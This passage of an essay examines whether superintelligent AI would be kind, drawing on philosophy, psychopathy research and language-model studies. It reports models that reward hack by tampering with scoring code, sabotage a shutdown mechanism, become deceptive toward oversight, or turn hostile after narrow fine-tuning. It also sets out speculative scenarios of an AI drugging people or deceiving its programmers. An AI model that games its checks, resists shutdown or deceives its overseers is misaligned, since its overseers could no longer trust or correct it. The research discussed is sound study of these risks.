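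Myers and Everett (2026) note in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* that some writers have used the philosopher Alan Gewirth's work to argue that AIs would converge on certain moral systems. Gewirth reasoned that any agent must claim freedom and wellbeing as rights, because it cannot act without them, and must then grant the same rights to every other agent or contradict itself. The weak step is from needing something to claiming a right to it. The cube agent needs freedom to make cubes in the same sense that it needs electricity, and it can try to secure both without thinking that anyone owes it either. It can therefore deny them to the residents without contradicting itself.

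Even if rational minds did converge on the true morality, people might not like the result. In a passage Häggström cites, Bostrom supposes that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that followed it would convert as much matter as possible into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are inefficient at producing pleasure, so it would replace them. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which the AI would leave people the Milky Way and use the rest of the accessible universe. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* accepts that if killing everyone really were objectively good, people should not try to prevent it. An Oxford University Press publication raises the concern that a superintelligence designed to be friendly might discover some higher purpose in which humans don't matter, and reluctantly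 set them aside.

Häggström thinks the possibility of a benign moral truth lowers the risk from superintelligence without removing it. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at around 10 per cent.

### Feeling another's pain

The philosopher David Pearce bases his hope on a different kind of knowledge. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, he argues that a mind can represent pain in two ways. It can represent the formal facts, such as what causes pain and how people in pain behave, or it can represent what pain is like. He thinks that a mind with only the formal facts is missing something real about the world, and that a mind can fully represent what pain is like only by feeling it.

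Pearce's model is mirror-touch synaesthesia. People with this condition feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else being touched. He imagines a "full-spectrum" superintelligence with a much stronger form of this ability, which would understand each person's feelings better than the person does. It could not casually hurt anyone, because it would feel the pain as its own. Pearce thinks that sociopaths, who know that their victims suffer but don't care, have an intellectual defect as well as a moral one, and that ordinary people share it to a lesser degree.

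An AI doesn't need to have felt pain to predict what people in pain will do, even if Pearce is right that someone who has never felt pain doesn't fully know what it is like. A vet can tell from a horse's gait which leg hurts, and what will relieve it, without feeling anything in her own leg. An AI could learn from medical records, films and conversations which injuries make people scream, how long they take to recover and whom they blame. Even if feeling people's pain would improve its predictions, it could in principle learn to make equally good ones without feeling it, by correcting its errors.

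Pearce accepts much of this. He says that an insentient machine might convert all the world's matter into bliss or misery with no insight into what it was doing. The host of the website that published his essay comments that an unconscious AI could take over the world, though it would not count as full-spectrum. The argument therefore does not show whether the first superintelligence will be full-spectrum. Another commenter, G Gordon Worley III, objects that Pearce assumes an AI would understand others as humans do, by modeling them with the same machinery it uses to model itself. Worley sees no reason to expect this kind of empathy in a mind that works differently.

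An AI that felt everyone's pain would have a reason to end that feeling, but helping the person in pain is only one way to do so. A visitor who cannot bear to see a patient suffer may leave the ward. Psychologists measure "personal distress", an unpleasant feeling about oneself when others suffer, separately from "empathic concern", which is compassion for the sufferer. An AI with only personal distress might disconnect the mechanism that copied the pain. It might also kill the sufferers painlessly, which would end both their pain and its own.

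Pearce's essay contains some evidence against the idea that shared feeling is enough to make people kind. He expects that if people could read each other's minds directly, most would find it traumatic and society would collapse in acrimony, unless a drug such as MDMA kept everyone affectionate. He blames the limitations of human minds for this. But if people need the drug to be kind to those whose feelings they share, then something besides the sharing makes them kind.

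The superintelligence Pearce describes would care about the happiness of all sentient beings, and it might treat a human's wish to remain human as an obstacle. He allows that it might rearrange a person's matter and energy into "a blissful smart angel".

### Psychopathy and the gap between knowing and caring

Both sides of the argument cite psychopaths. Dung suggests that they may be real amoralists, who understand morality but are unmoved by it. Railton cites their cognitive deficits as a sign that moral learning and general learning go together. Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by a lack of remorse, shallow emotions, and manipulative and risky behaviour. Researchers usually treat it as a matter of degree and study how people's scores for psychopathic traits relate to their moral judgement and empathy.

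In 2010, Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser argued that psychopaths can tell right from wrong but don't care enough to act on it. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of psychopathy and moral decisions, cites some support for this explanation. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) reported in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* that in dilemmas about harming one person to save several others, people with more psychopathic traits are more likely to choose the harm, but not more likely to judge it right.

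Other studies find that the judgements themselves differ. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes an influential study in which psychiatric patients legally classified as having psychopathic disorder struggled to distinguish moral offences, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) reviews research that separates people's sensitivity to moral norms from their sensitivity to consequences and their general preference for doing nothing. People higher in psychopathy tend to be less sensitive to norms, a result that has held up well across studies. Some studies also find that they are less sensitive to consequences, but others do not.

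*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* (Cardinale and Marsh, 2015) may explain some of the disagreement. In three studies, participants were asked separately about physically hurting people and frightening them. Psychopathy impaired judgements about causing fear but hardly affected those about physical harm. So at least part of the problem is poor judgement, which better motivation alone would not fix.

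Research on empathy is similarly mixed. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (2025) pooled 11 studies of psychopathy and affective empathy, or being moved by others' feelings. *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* (2026) measured affective and cognitive empathy with questionnaires and performance tests. *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates’ Cognitive Empathy* (2022) tested whether prisoners could identify emotions from photographs of people's eyes. *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* (2025) pooled eight studies, mostly of male offenders, averaging about 275 participants.

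| Measure | Source | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|---|
| Affective empathy, 11 studies | *Cold hearts and dark minds* | −0.35 |
| Affective empathy, performance test | *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* | −0.35 |
| Affective empathy, questionnaire | *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* | −0.39 |
| Cognitive empathy, performance test | *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* | −0.04 |
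| Cognitive empathy, questionnaire | *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits* | −0.55 |
| Identifying emotions from eyes | *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates’ Cognitive Empathy* | 0.09 |
| Emotional responsiveness, eight studies | *Comparing the relationship between emotional responsiveness and psychopathy across assessment types* | −0.01 |

A correlation of −0.35 is moderate. Differences in psychopathy account for about 12 per cent of the differences in affective empathy (0.35 squared), so many people with high psychopathy scores are still moved by others' feelings. The correlations of −0.04 and 0.09 are too small to distinguish from chance. On these tests, people with more psychopathic traits read emotions about as well as anyone else, though they rate their own understanding much lower on questionnaires. The near-zero result for emotional responsiveness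 is a reason not to picture every psychopath as emotionally cold.

*Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (Burghart, Sahm and colleagues, 2024) cites two meta-analyses that found deficits in both cognitive and affective empathy, slightly larger for affective empathy. The popular view that psychopaths lack only affective empathy is therefore too simple. *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal* (2016), a review of research on moral judgement, reports that people with psychopathy are worse at recognising sad and fearful expressions. They do well at working out what others think when the task involves no emotion.

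Burghart and colleagues also tested a possible reason for the low empathy by giving questionnaires to 315 people from the general community and 50 patients in a forensic hospital. In both groups, difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings accounted for part of the link between psychopathic traits and low empathy. They collected all the answers at one time, so they could not establish what caused what. But the result fits theories in which people understand others' emotions partly by consulting their own.

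This is some support for Railton and Pearce in the case of humans. A person who feels little fear may have trouble recognising it in others, and may then misjudge how bad it is to frighten them. Caring less and understanding less seem to be connected in people, but only loosely, since some people read emotions well and are little moved by them.

The connection between feeling fear and understanding it in others may not exist in a machine. If humans learn about other people's fear through their own, those who lack fear will have gaps in what they know. An AI could learn what they miss from millions of descriptions and reactions, without ever being afraid. Psychopaths are therefore an imperfect model for an indifferent superintelligence, whose knowledge of feelings could be complete. Studies of psychopaths also cannot prove that such a mind is possible, because they compare averages across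 people with partial deficits. They do show that skill at reading emotions is poor evidence of concern, even among humans, who all have similar brains.

### Why people expect intelligent machines to be kind

People seem to draw the opposite conclusion about machines. Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies, with 3,895 participants in total, to test whether people infer that an intelligent AI is also moral. The main studies recruited only in Britain. In several studies, participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Some versions described the character as very intelligent or very unintelligent. In others, a breakthrough suddenly raised the character's intelligence from very low to superhuman.

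Three of the studies separated moral competence from moral motivation. Competence covered knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an act was right or wrong. Motivation covered wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. The researchers told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they were. Under that definition, there is good reason to expect a more intelligent agent to have more moral competence, but little reason to expect it to have more moral motivation.

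Participants expected both moral competence and moral motivation to rise with intelligence. In a study of 362 people, ratings of OmegaAI's moral motivation rose by 1.07 standard deviations after the breakthrough, a large effect, while Tom's rose by 0.56. In another study, 365 people estimated directly how much the increase in intelligence would change each trait. They expected moral competence to rise more than moral motivation, but still expected a substantial rise in motivation, about the same for Tom and OmegaAI.

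Trust followed the same pattern more closely than fear did. When asked directly, participants expected the more intelligent AI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. In other studies, higher intelligence made the AI seem slightly less dangerous or made no difference. Participants who expected a larger rise in moral motivation tended to expect a larger rise in trustworthiness and less danger.

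These were ratings of imaginary characters, so they may not match how people treat AI systems they use. They also cannot show whether the orthogonality thesis is true. But they suggest that the idea of a brilliant, indifferent machine seems wrong to many people before they consider any argument about it.

Myers and Everett note that the intuition may be roughly accurate about current AI, because more capable systems tend to agree better with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to developers' safety training. A capable model without that training would lack the same moral alignment, but someone who judged it by its intelligence would trust it just as much.

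## What language models show about understanding and caring

In Bensinger's warning about an AI that knows what people want but doesn't care, programmers give the AI its goal before it understands people. The developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, work in nearly the opposite order. They first train a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, a stage called pretraining. The model can better predict how a letter of condolence continues if it can work out how the bereaved reader will feel. After pretraining, developers train the model to behave in a particular way, usually as a helpful assistant, by showing it examples of good answers or rewarding it for giving them.

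A language model already has some grasp of what people mean by cruelty, comfort and consent before anyone trains it to act. Developers can use these concepts instead of defining happiness in code. But people disagree about whether this makes it easier to build an AI that cares.

### Barnett's argument and the reply

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argues that the success of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, should make Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger more optimistic. He divides the problem of building a benevolent AI into two parts. The first, which he calls value identification, is to obtain a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person does. The second is to make an AI care about maximising that function.

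Barnett thinks that all three writers, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used to expect both parts to be hard. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he discussed the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI.

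Unlike the broom, GPT-4 generally did what users meant, even when their words literally implied something else, and it gave sensible answers to ethical questions. Barnett claims that GPT-4 both understands human values and gives its judgements when asked, so people could ask a later model to rate outcomes and build those ratings into another machine as its goal. If an AI understood human values but lied about them or said nothing, nobody could use what it knew.

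The usual reply is that the warnings were about an AI's motivation. Soares recalls people saying that an AI could read Wikipedia, observe some humans and work out what they value, and that the hard part was making it care. Barnett agrees that nobody at MIRI expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them.

The part of his argument that still stands is mostly about timing. One reviewer of his essay describes the older view as holding that a superintelligence could extract human values into a usable form, but would kill everyone before this was any help. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised another person's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Bensinger has since admitted that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language so well before it could match humans in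 science generally. People can now question a system that understands human values without putting the world at risk, a possibility Bensinger's parable did not allow for.

It is less clear that such a system's ratings would make a safe goal. Suppose a model rates 999 plans out of 1,000 correctly. Someone who asks it about one ordinary plan will almost always get a good answer. But a powerful AI that searches a million plans for the highest rating will encounter about 1,000 that the model misjudges, and the highest-rated plan may well be one of them. Barnett replies that demanding better than human judgement is unreasonable, because Yudkowsky's own essays describe human values as the judgements an ordinary person would make. That is a fair reading of the essays, but an ordinary person's judgement would also be unsafe as a goal if a much cleverer machine searched for plans that happened to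 fool it.

Barnett's claim gains support whenever a model judges outcomes as well as people do, and in 2023 he offered to bet that models soon would. His opponents can accept all such results, because an indifferent AI would have the same skill. They look instead at cases where a model knows what people want but its training has rewarded something else.

### How well models read people

Language models do very well on written tests of cognitive empathy. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five published tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times in separate conversations. The models averaged 81 per cent, while the people in the tests' original validation studies averaged 56 per cent.

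| What the test asks | Models (%) | Humans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The most effective action for someone in a distressing situation | 78 | 52 |
| The emotion a person is most likely to feel | 78 | 60 |
| The two emotions a person feels in a longer story | 85 | 67 |
| The most helpful thoughts when upset at work | 86 | 56 |
| How to deal with another person's emotions at work | 75 | 45 |

In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker has to choose among joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. In another, a colleague bursts into tears because he has just lost his job, and the test-taker has a meeting in ten minutes.

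The models probably did not just memorise the answers, although the full question lists of some of these tests are online. The questions of the test about helpful thoughts are under copyright, and the models still beat the humans on it by 30 percentage points, as much as on any other test. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new questions for the tests. When 467 people took both the original tests and its versions, the two were equally difficult on average, and raters found that 88 per cent of its scenarios did not closely resemble any original.

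The scores compare models with humans only roughly. The human groups were mostly students in their early twenties, with some online workers. The test about other people's emotions also asks what the test-taker would most likely do, so someone might know that the best response is to comfort the colleague but honestly answer that he would go to his meeting. The correct answers were based on expert judgment or psychological theory, in a Western setting. Schlegel and colleagues also warn that real conversations are more ambiguous than short stories with a list of options.

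Models also do well when they have to write their own answers. *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* reports results on a scale where respondents describe how characters in short scenes would feel. ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard both scored 97, while French men averaged about 56 and French women about 59.

Other tests measure whether models can work out what people believe. In a typical false-belief task, a girl puts her chocolate in a cupboard, her brother moves it while she is out, and the test-taker has to say where she will look. Schlegel and colleagues cite Michal Kosinski's finding that newer models did better at such tasks than older ones, and Tomer Ullman's 2023 finding that trivial changes to the stories could make models fail. A model that followed the girl's beliefs should cope with such changes, so the early successes may have depended partly on familiar wording.

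Schlegel and colleagues point out that none of these tests measures affective empathy. A model can choose "relief" as Alfonso's emotion without being glad for him.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that a small amount of bad training can change how a model treats people in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 requests for computer code. Each request was answered with code that had security holes and no warning about them. Afterward, in conversations that had nothing to do with code, the model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, or argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

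The effect also appears outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI report training versions of GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. One version, trained only on bad advice about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when a user asked for ways to make money quickly. Versions trained on good advice about the same subjects did not go wrong in this way. Training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice.

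These models seem to have kept their knowledge. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless. The new model did as well as the original on a standard test of truthfulness. It also gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as what to do when bored on a road trip. But when the user was bored on a *fishing* trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

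This is some evidence that real AI systems can know things without caring about people. A few thousand examples changed how the model treated people, apparently without making it worse at telling truth from falsehood. But the misbehaving models resemble human villains more than the cube agent, which harms people only because they are in its way. They seem to have learned hostility along with bad advice, as if both belonged to one type of person. This is roughly what one would expect if, as Heylighen believes, language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, although those values evidently include bad ones.

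### Explanations for the effect

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to characters that a model has learned to imitate. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into components that people can try to interpret. They identified the ten components, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled misconduct, and named the most powerful one the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the badly trained versions behave better. The phrase "bad boy persona" even appeared in the written reasoning of some models. On this account, a model has learned from a great deal of fiction and argument how malicious people talk, and the bad training makes it talk like them.

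A second explanation is that the model learns from what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions. Betley's team also trained a model on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes, and found no general misconduct. The code was still insecure, but an assistant that provides it for a lesson is not harming anyone. Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained this way did misbehave when the test questions mentioned an educational purpose, so the harmless framing had hidden part of the effect.

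Some of the effect may have little to do with malice. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on harmless but odd material for *Position*, a critique of research that describes AI failures in human terms. They counted 5.88 per cent of its coherent answers as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52 per cent after training on scatological material. Any unusual training may therefore make a model slightly more likely to give misaligned answers. Researchers usually have another AI model judge the answers, and the team found that the share of the same answers rated misaligned ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent, depending on the judge and on how they treated borderline scores.

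Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect more carefully in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight openly available models on 13 harmful datasets and tested for eight kinds of misconduct, such as deception and sycophancy, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. If a model misbehaves at rate *r* before training and *r′* afterwards, its score is (*r′* − *r*)/(1 − *r*), the increase in misconduct as a share of the largest increase possible. For example, a model that goes from 20 to 60 per cent scores 0.4/0.8, or 0.5.

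The average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Models trained on good answers to the same questions scored close to zero, so the bad answers caused most of the change. But part of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability, because it also got worse at ordinary tasks. The training method may have barely affected Qwen, because it left much of that model's unusual design untouched.

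Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and how well it resists bad training. If intelligence tended to bring good values, one might expect larger models to resist better. But size is only a rough guide to ability, and the largest model they tested was far from the most capable. A model's earlier training does seem to matter. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity before the bad training partly predicts which questions it will answer badly afterwards.

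Domingues and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet decide between the main explanations, because researchers have supported each with different models and data.

### Cheating that a model can recognise

In the experiments above, researchers set out to make a model worse, but there is also evidence from models that developers trained to be useful. METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI, gave such models difficult software and research tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that some obtained impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or tampering with the task instead of solving the problem. The models showed awareness that users did not want this, and disavowed such strategies when asked. METR concluded that they understood what users wanted but seemed misaligned with it.

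Training by reward could easily produce such behaviour. Suppose a model is learning to write programs, and the developers reward it whenever a program passes an automatic check. An honest attempt passes 40 per cent of the time, while a trick meant to fool the check passes 95 per cent. Training will then strengthen the trick more often than honest work. The model may be able to predict that the trick would annoy the developers, but it still gets the reward unless they catch the trick.

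The cheating also has more innocent explanations. Gupta and colleagues list several possible causes of the same behaviour, including unclear instructions, role-play, a learned habit of finishing the task by any means, and a real internal goal. In one study they cite, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, which looked like an instinct for self-preservation. Later work traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the incentive to complete the task.

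Unclear instructions are a less likely explanation of METR's cases, because METR had tested its tasks on people to make sure the instructions were clear. A habit of finishing the task remains quite plausible. Training also shapes a model's statement that it would not cheat, and the model makes that statement in a different situation from the one in which it cheats. Its knowledge may not have influenced it while it was working. This makes little difference to the user, because the model cheated despite having the relevant knowledge.

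Wang and colleagues found that models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage human oversight after learning to cheat on real coding tasks, but they did not become malicious in general.

### Evidence that good conduct generalises

Good behaviour also spreads beyond the examples used to teach it. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become generally hostile after training on insecure code, and trained it further on harmless examples. After about 200 of them, the model no longer misbehaved on their tests. Even harmless examples on subjects unrelated to good behaviour could help. The model seems to have kept a well-developed helpful character that a little training could bring back.

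Some of this good character may come from pretraining and from learning to be helpful. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, without any training to refuse harmful ones. It scored 7 per cent on their measure of misconduct, in a few narrow areas. One was serious, because the model sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users. But it did not show general malice, which suggests that an AI trained on human writing does not need separate training to avoid wishing people harm in most conversations.

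Safety training can partly protect a model from the effects of harmful training later. When the OpenAI team rewarded models for giving wrong advice, models with earlier safety training misbehaved less than models without it. The team did not see this protection when it instead trained models on written examples of bad advice.

More capable models also tend to agree better with human moral judgements, an encouraging pattern that Myers and Everett attribute largely to safety training. In a later comment on his essay, Barnett similarly says that language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended, and that older fears of machines rigidly pursuing a flawed goal do not fit them well. A model could agree with human judgements merely by predicting them, as it could score well on an emotional intelligence test, but acting on them in millions of ordinary conversations shows more than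 knowledge. Developers have evidently connected much of models' understanding of people to their behaviour, which the indifferent-AI scenario might suggest is very difficult.

But the repairs are not always as thorough as they look. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful, honest and harmless conversations. Even after all 10,000, models that behaved well on the usual questions could still misbehave when a question contained cues from the insecure-code training, such as an instruction to format the answer as code. Mixing good examples with the bad ones had a similar result. When 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions, but to 25 per cent of those that asked for the code format.

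### From present models to a superintelligence

Good conduct is strong evidence of concern only if an AI without concern would probably have behaved differently. Suppose a model that cares about people would pass a test 99 per cent of the time, and a model that has only learned to give approved answers would pass 97 per cent of the time. If both kinds seem equally likely at first, a pass raises the probability that the model cares from 50 per cent to about 50.5 per cent. Most everyday conversations are like this test. On a harder test, where the model could gain by hurting someone and expected nobody to notice, the pass rates might be 90 and 30 per cent, and a pass would raise the probability from 50 to 75 per cent.

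Passing many easy tests does not make up for this. In the fish experiment, the researchers asked eight ordinary questions a hundred times each. If none of the 800 answers is bad, the usual statistical rule puts the true rate of bad answers to such questions below about 0.4 per cent (3/800). That limit does not apply to the fishing-trip question, which the same model answered badly at more than twenty times that rate. A superintelligence might meet many situations that its developers never tested, including some in which nobody could stop it.

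The bad conduct is equally weak evidence that a superintelligence would be hostile or indifferent. Researchers produced the hostile models deliberately, some models hardly changed under the same training, and training on a couple of hundred examples largely reversed the change on standard tests. An agent with a settled final goal would have a reason to resist such changes, but as far as the experiments show, these models have no such goal. The fish-recipe model behaves like different characters in different conversations, so it may have no single underlying goal.

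A superintelligence might have more settled goals than present models, and its developers would probably train it differently. If they relied heavily on rewards for completing difficult tasks, the cheating that METR observed would be a better guide to its motives than polite conversation. If they found ways to preserve good character under that pressure, the results on re-training would be more relevant. Researchers can use present models to help find out which methods do this, provided they test the models with unfamiliar cues and real opportunities to gain by cheating.

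## How a goal of human happiness can lead to drugging people

Some language models that METR tested got high scores by tampering with the test, although they could tell that users wanted the work done properly. An AI whose final goal is human happiness could go wrong similarly. Its developers cannot program happiness directly, so they use a proxy such as smiles. The AI then looks for the plan that scores highest on that proxy, including plans the developers never thought of. If drugging people raises the score further or with less effort than improving their lives, the AI will drug them.

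Programmers need a proxy for happiness because, as Bostrom explains in *Superintelligence* (2014), computer languages have no built-in term for it. A programmer who defines happiness as "enjoyment of the potentialities inherent in our human nature" has only replaced one undefined term with another. The definition must eventually be expressed in terms of arithmetic and the contents of computer memory, so the programmer has to find something a machine can count.

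### Hibbard's proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison suggested judging people's happiness by its outward signs. He distrusted fixed laws like Asimov's laws for robots, because laws are ambiguous and he feared a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give machines emotions instead, above all an unconditional love for all humans. Developers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build that ability permanently into a more powerful machine, which would receive positive reinforcement when people seemed happy and negative when they seemed unhappy.

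Hibbard foresaw some of the dangers, and warned that a machine that only maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people. If nine people have a happiness of 8 and a tenth has 2, the average is 7.4, but it rises to 8 if the tenth person dies. Hibbard preferred the example of a mother, who values each child and gives most attention to the one who needs it. He also advised against building machines that want to be with people, since people may want to be alone. A machine could instead value people's wish to be with it, but a powerful enough machine might satisfy that value by making people crave its company.

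### The argument about tiny smiling faces

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter that used Hibbard's proposal as an example of a technical failure. He wrote that an AI trained on examples of smiles might, once powerful enough, fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard replied in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that this story contradicts itself, because the AI is clever enough to control the galaxy but cannot tell a smiley from a human face. He pointed out that software was already identifying individual people in surveillance video.

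Yudkowsky never denied that a superintelligence could tell a smiley from a human smile, but his 2008 essay "Magical Categories" argues that this ability is not enough. Telling a smiley from a photograph of a face is easy because the pixels differ. But deciding whether the smiley counts as a smile requires a rule, and many rules fit the same training examples.

For example, there are 2^3 = 8 possible images made of three black or white pixels, and 2^8 = 256 rules for sorting them into smiles and non-smiles. If a trainer labels five of the images, each of the other three could still be a smile or a non-smile, so 2^3 = 8 rules agree with every label. Yudkowsky's own example is an image of 256 by 256 pixels. There are 2^65,536 such images, and therefore 2^(2^65,536) rules.

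He illustrates the danger with an old story that may not be true. Researchers trained a neural network for the US Army on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It correctly sorted 100 photographs it had not seen, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

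An AI trained on smiles would face a much bigger change in circumstances. While it was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so its trainers would have no molecular smileys to label as non-smiles. Once it could make them, it would be too late to correct it. In a 2006 email to Hibbard, Yudkowsky writes that the programmers' frowns would count for little against a vast number of tiny smiles. One commenter on "Magical Categories" adds that a clever AI might behave well early on mainly to deceive its programmers, since the smiles it earned by pleasing them would be trivial compared with what it could produce later.

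Hibbard answered that people agree very widely about what a human is. He argued that an AI rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify things as they do, and people agree that a molecular smiley is not a person. He had already changed his design along these lines in 2004. In the new version, which he quoted in his first reply, the AI would keep relearning how to recognise humans and their happiness, and would be rewarded when the people it currently recognised agreed with it.

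This is a good answer to the smileys if the AI can get agreement only from real people. But Yudkowsky expected the same problem to recur with agreement in place of smiles. The AI might mass-produce tiny objects that it classified as programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!"

Hibbard also asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version of his proposal, in which the AI would recognise emotions as accurately as any human. It would count dead people as maximally unhappy, so that it had no reason to kill the miserable, and it would combine people's happiness in a way that gave it no reason to change the number of people. It would give unhappiness more weight than happiness and would model what made each person happy in the long term. These conditions prevent several disasters, but they don't stop the AI from drugging people, because a person on a drip that keeps working is alive, recognisably human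 and not unhappy. The extra weight on unhappiness would only affect who received the drug first.

Yudkowsky also argued that an AI whose concept of a smile matched Hibbard's exactly could still wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start copying them. Hibbard later conceded a related point in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), writing that the real error was that the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. By 2008 he had made long-term life satisfaction the goal, but even this much better measure had not removed the problem. He still rejected the claim about smileys and called it moot.

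### Plans that the designers did not consider

Hibbard imagined that his machine would introduce people to their ideal partners and solve social problems better than any army of social workers. A kind person would think of plans like these. According to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, people do not consider plans that they would hate, so a request sounds much safer to them than it is. In the essay, a man wants the Outcome Pump to get his mother out of a burning building, so he asks it to increase her distance from the building's centre. A gas main explodes and throws her body far away. If he forbids explosions, she may fall from a window and break her neck.

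Bostrom calls this kind of failure perverse instantiation. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to his book, describes it as an AI doing what someone asked in an unforeseen and destructive way. An article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) goes through several versions of his example. Programmers tell an AI to make people smile, and it paralyses their facial muscles. They forbid direct interference with the muscles, so it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they tell it to make people happy, it may put electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains and keep them in permanent bliss.

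Unlike the people with paralysed faces, those with electrodes might really feel wonderful. So might the people in Muehlhauser's jars, whose brains the AI has rewired. An AI that counts only pleasure would not need to keep people whole. Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, a review of Bostrom's book, mentions vats filled with trillions of human dopamine circuits and a constant supply of bliss-inducing chemicals.

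All these plans interfere with the same chain of causes. Good circumstances make people feel happy, their feelings show in their faces, and the AI's sensors register the faces. The designers want the AI to improve people's circumstances, but it can also raise its score by directly changing their feelings, their faces or the sensor readings.

| What the AI changes | Example | Do people feel happy? |
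|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | Better jobs, health and company | Often |
| Feelings | Drugs, electrodes or rewired brains | Yes, if the method works |
| Expressions | Paralysed smiling faces | Not necessarily |
| Objects that count as expressions | Molecular smileys | There may be no people left |
| Sensor readings | False images of smiling crowds | Not necessarily |

Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied false readings by imagining a "delusion box", a device that lets an AI alter its own observations. Hibbard (2014) sets out their argument in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. An AI that receives its reward as part of its observations can use the box to get the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If honest work earns 0.8 on average and the AI thinks the box exists with probability *P*, using the box is worth at least *P*, and not using it is worth at most 0.8*P* + (1 − *P*). Using the box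 is certain to be better once *P* exceeds 1/1.2, or about 83 per cent, and the AI can become that confident by exploring.

Hibbard proposes calculating the score from the AI's model of the world instead of its raw observations. He gives the example of his dogs, which he cannot see but is confident are resting in the kitchen. Their happiness matters to him, so he has a reason to avoid being deceived about it. An AI with this kind of goal would not accept false images of smiling crowds, but it might still drug people, because the drug changes the people themselves and an accurate world model would show them full of pleasure.

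### Loosemore's objection

Loosemore thinks these stories describe an impossible machine. Most of us would doubt the sanity of a person who seriously proposed to make everyone happy by rewiring their brains to enjoy sitting in bottles, yet Muehlhauser attributes the same plan to a superintelligence. In Loosemore's view, a system that overrides everyone's protests in the name of their happiness has misunderstood happiness. People expect a say in the matter, and they may be unsure what would make them happy or may not want too much happiness. He thinks a machine that cannot grasp this would also miss the subtleties it needed to outwit people, so it would be too incoherent to be dangerous.

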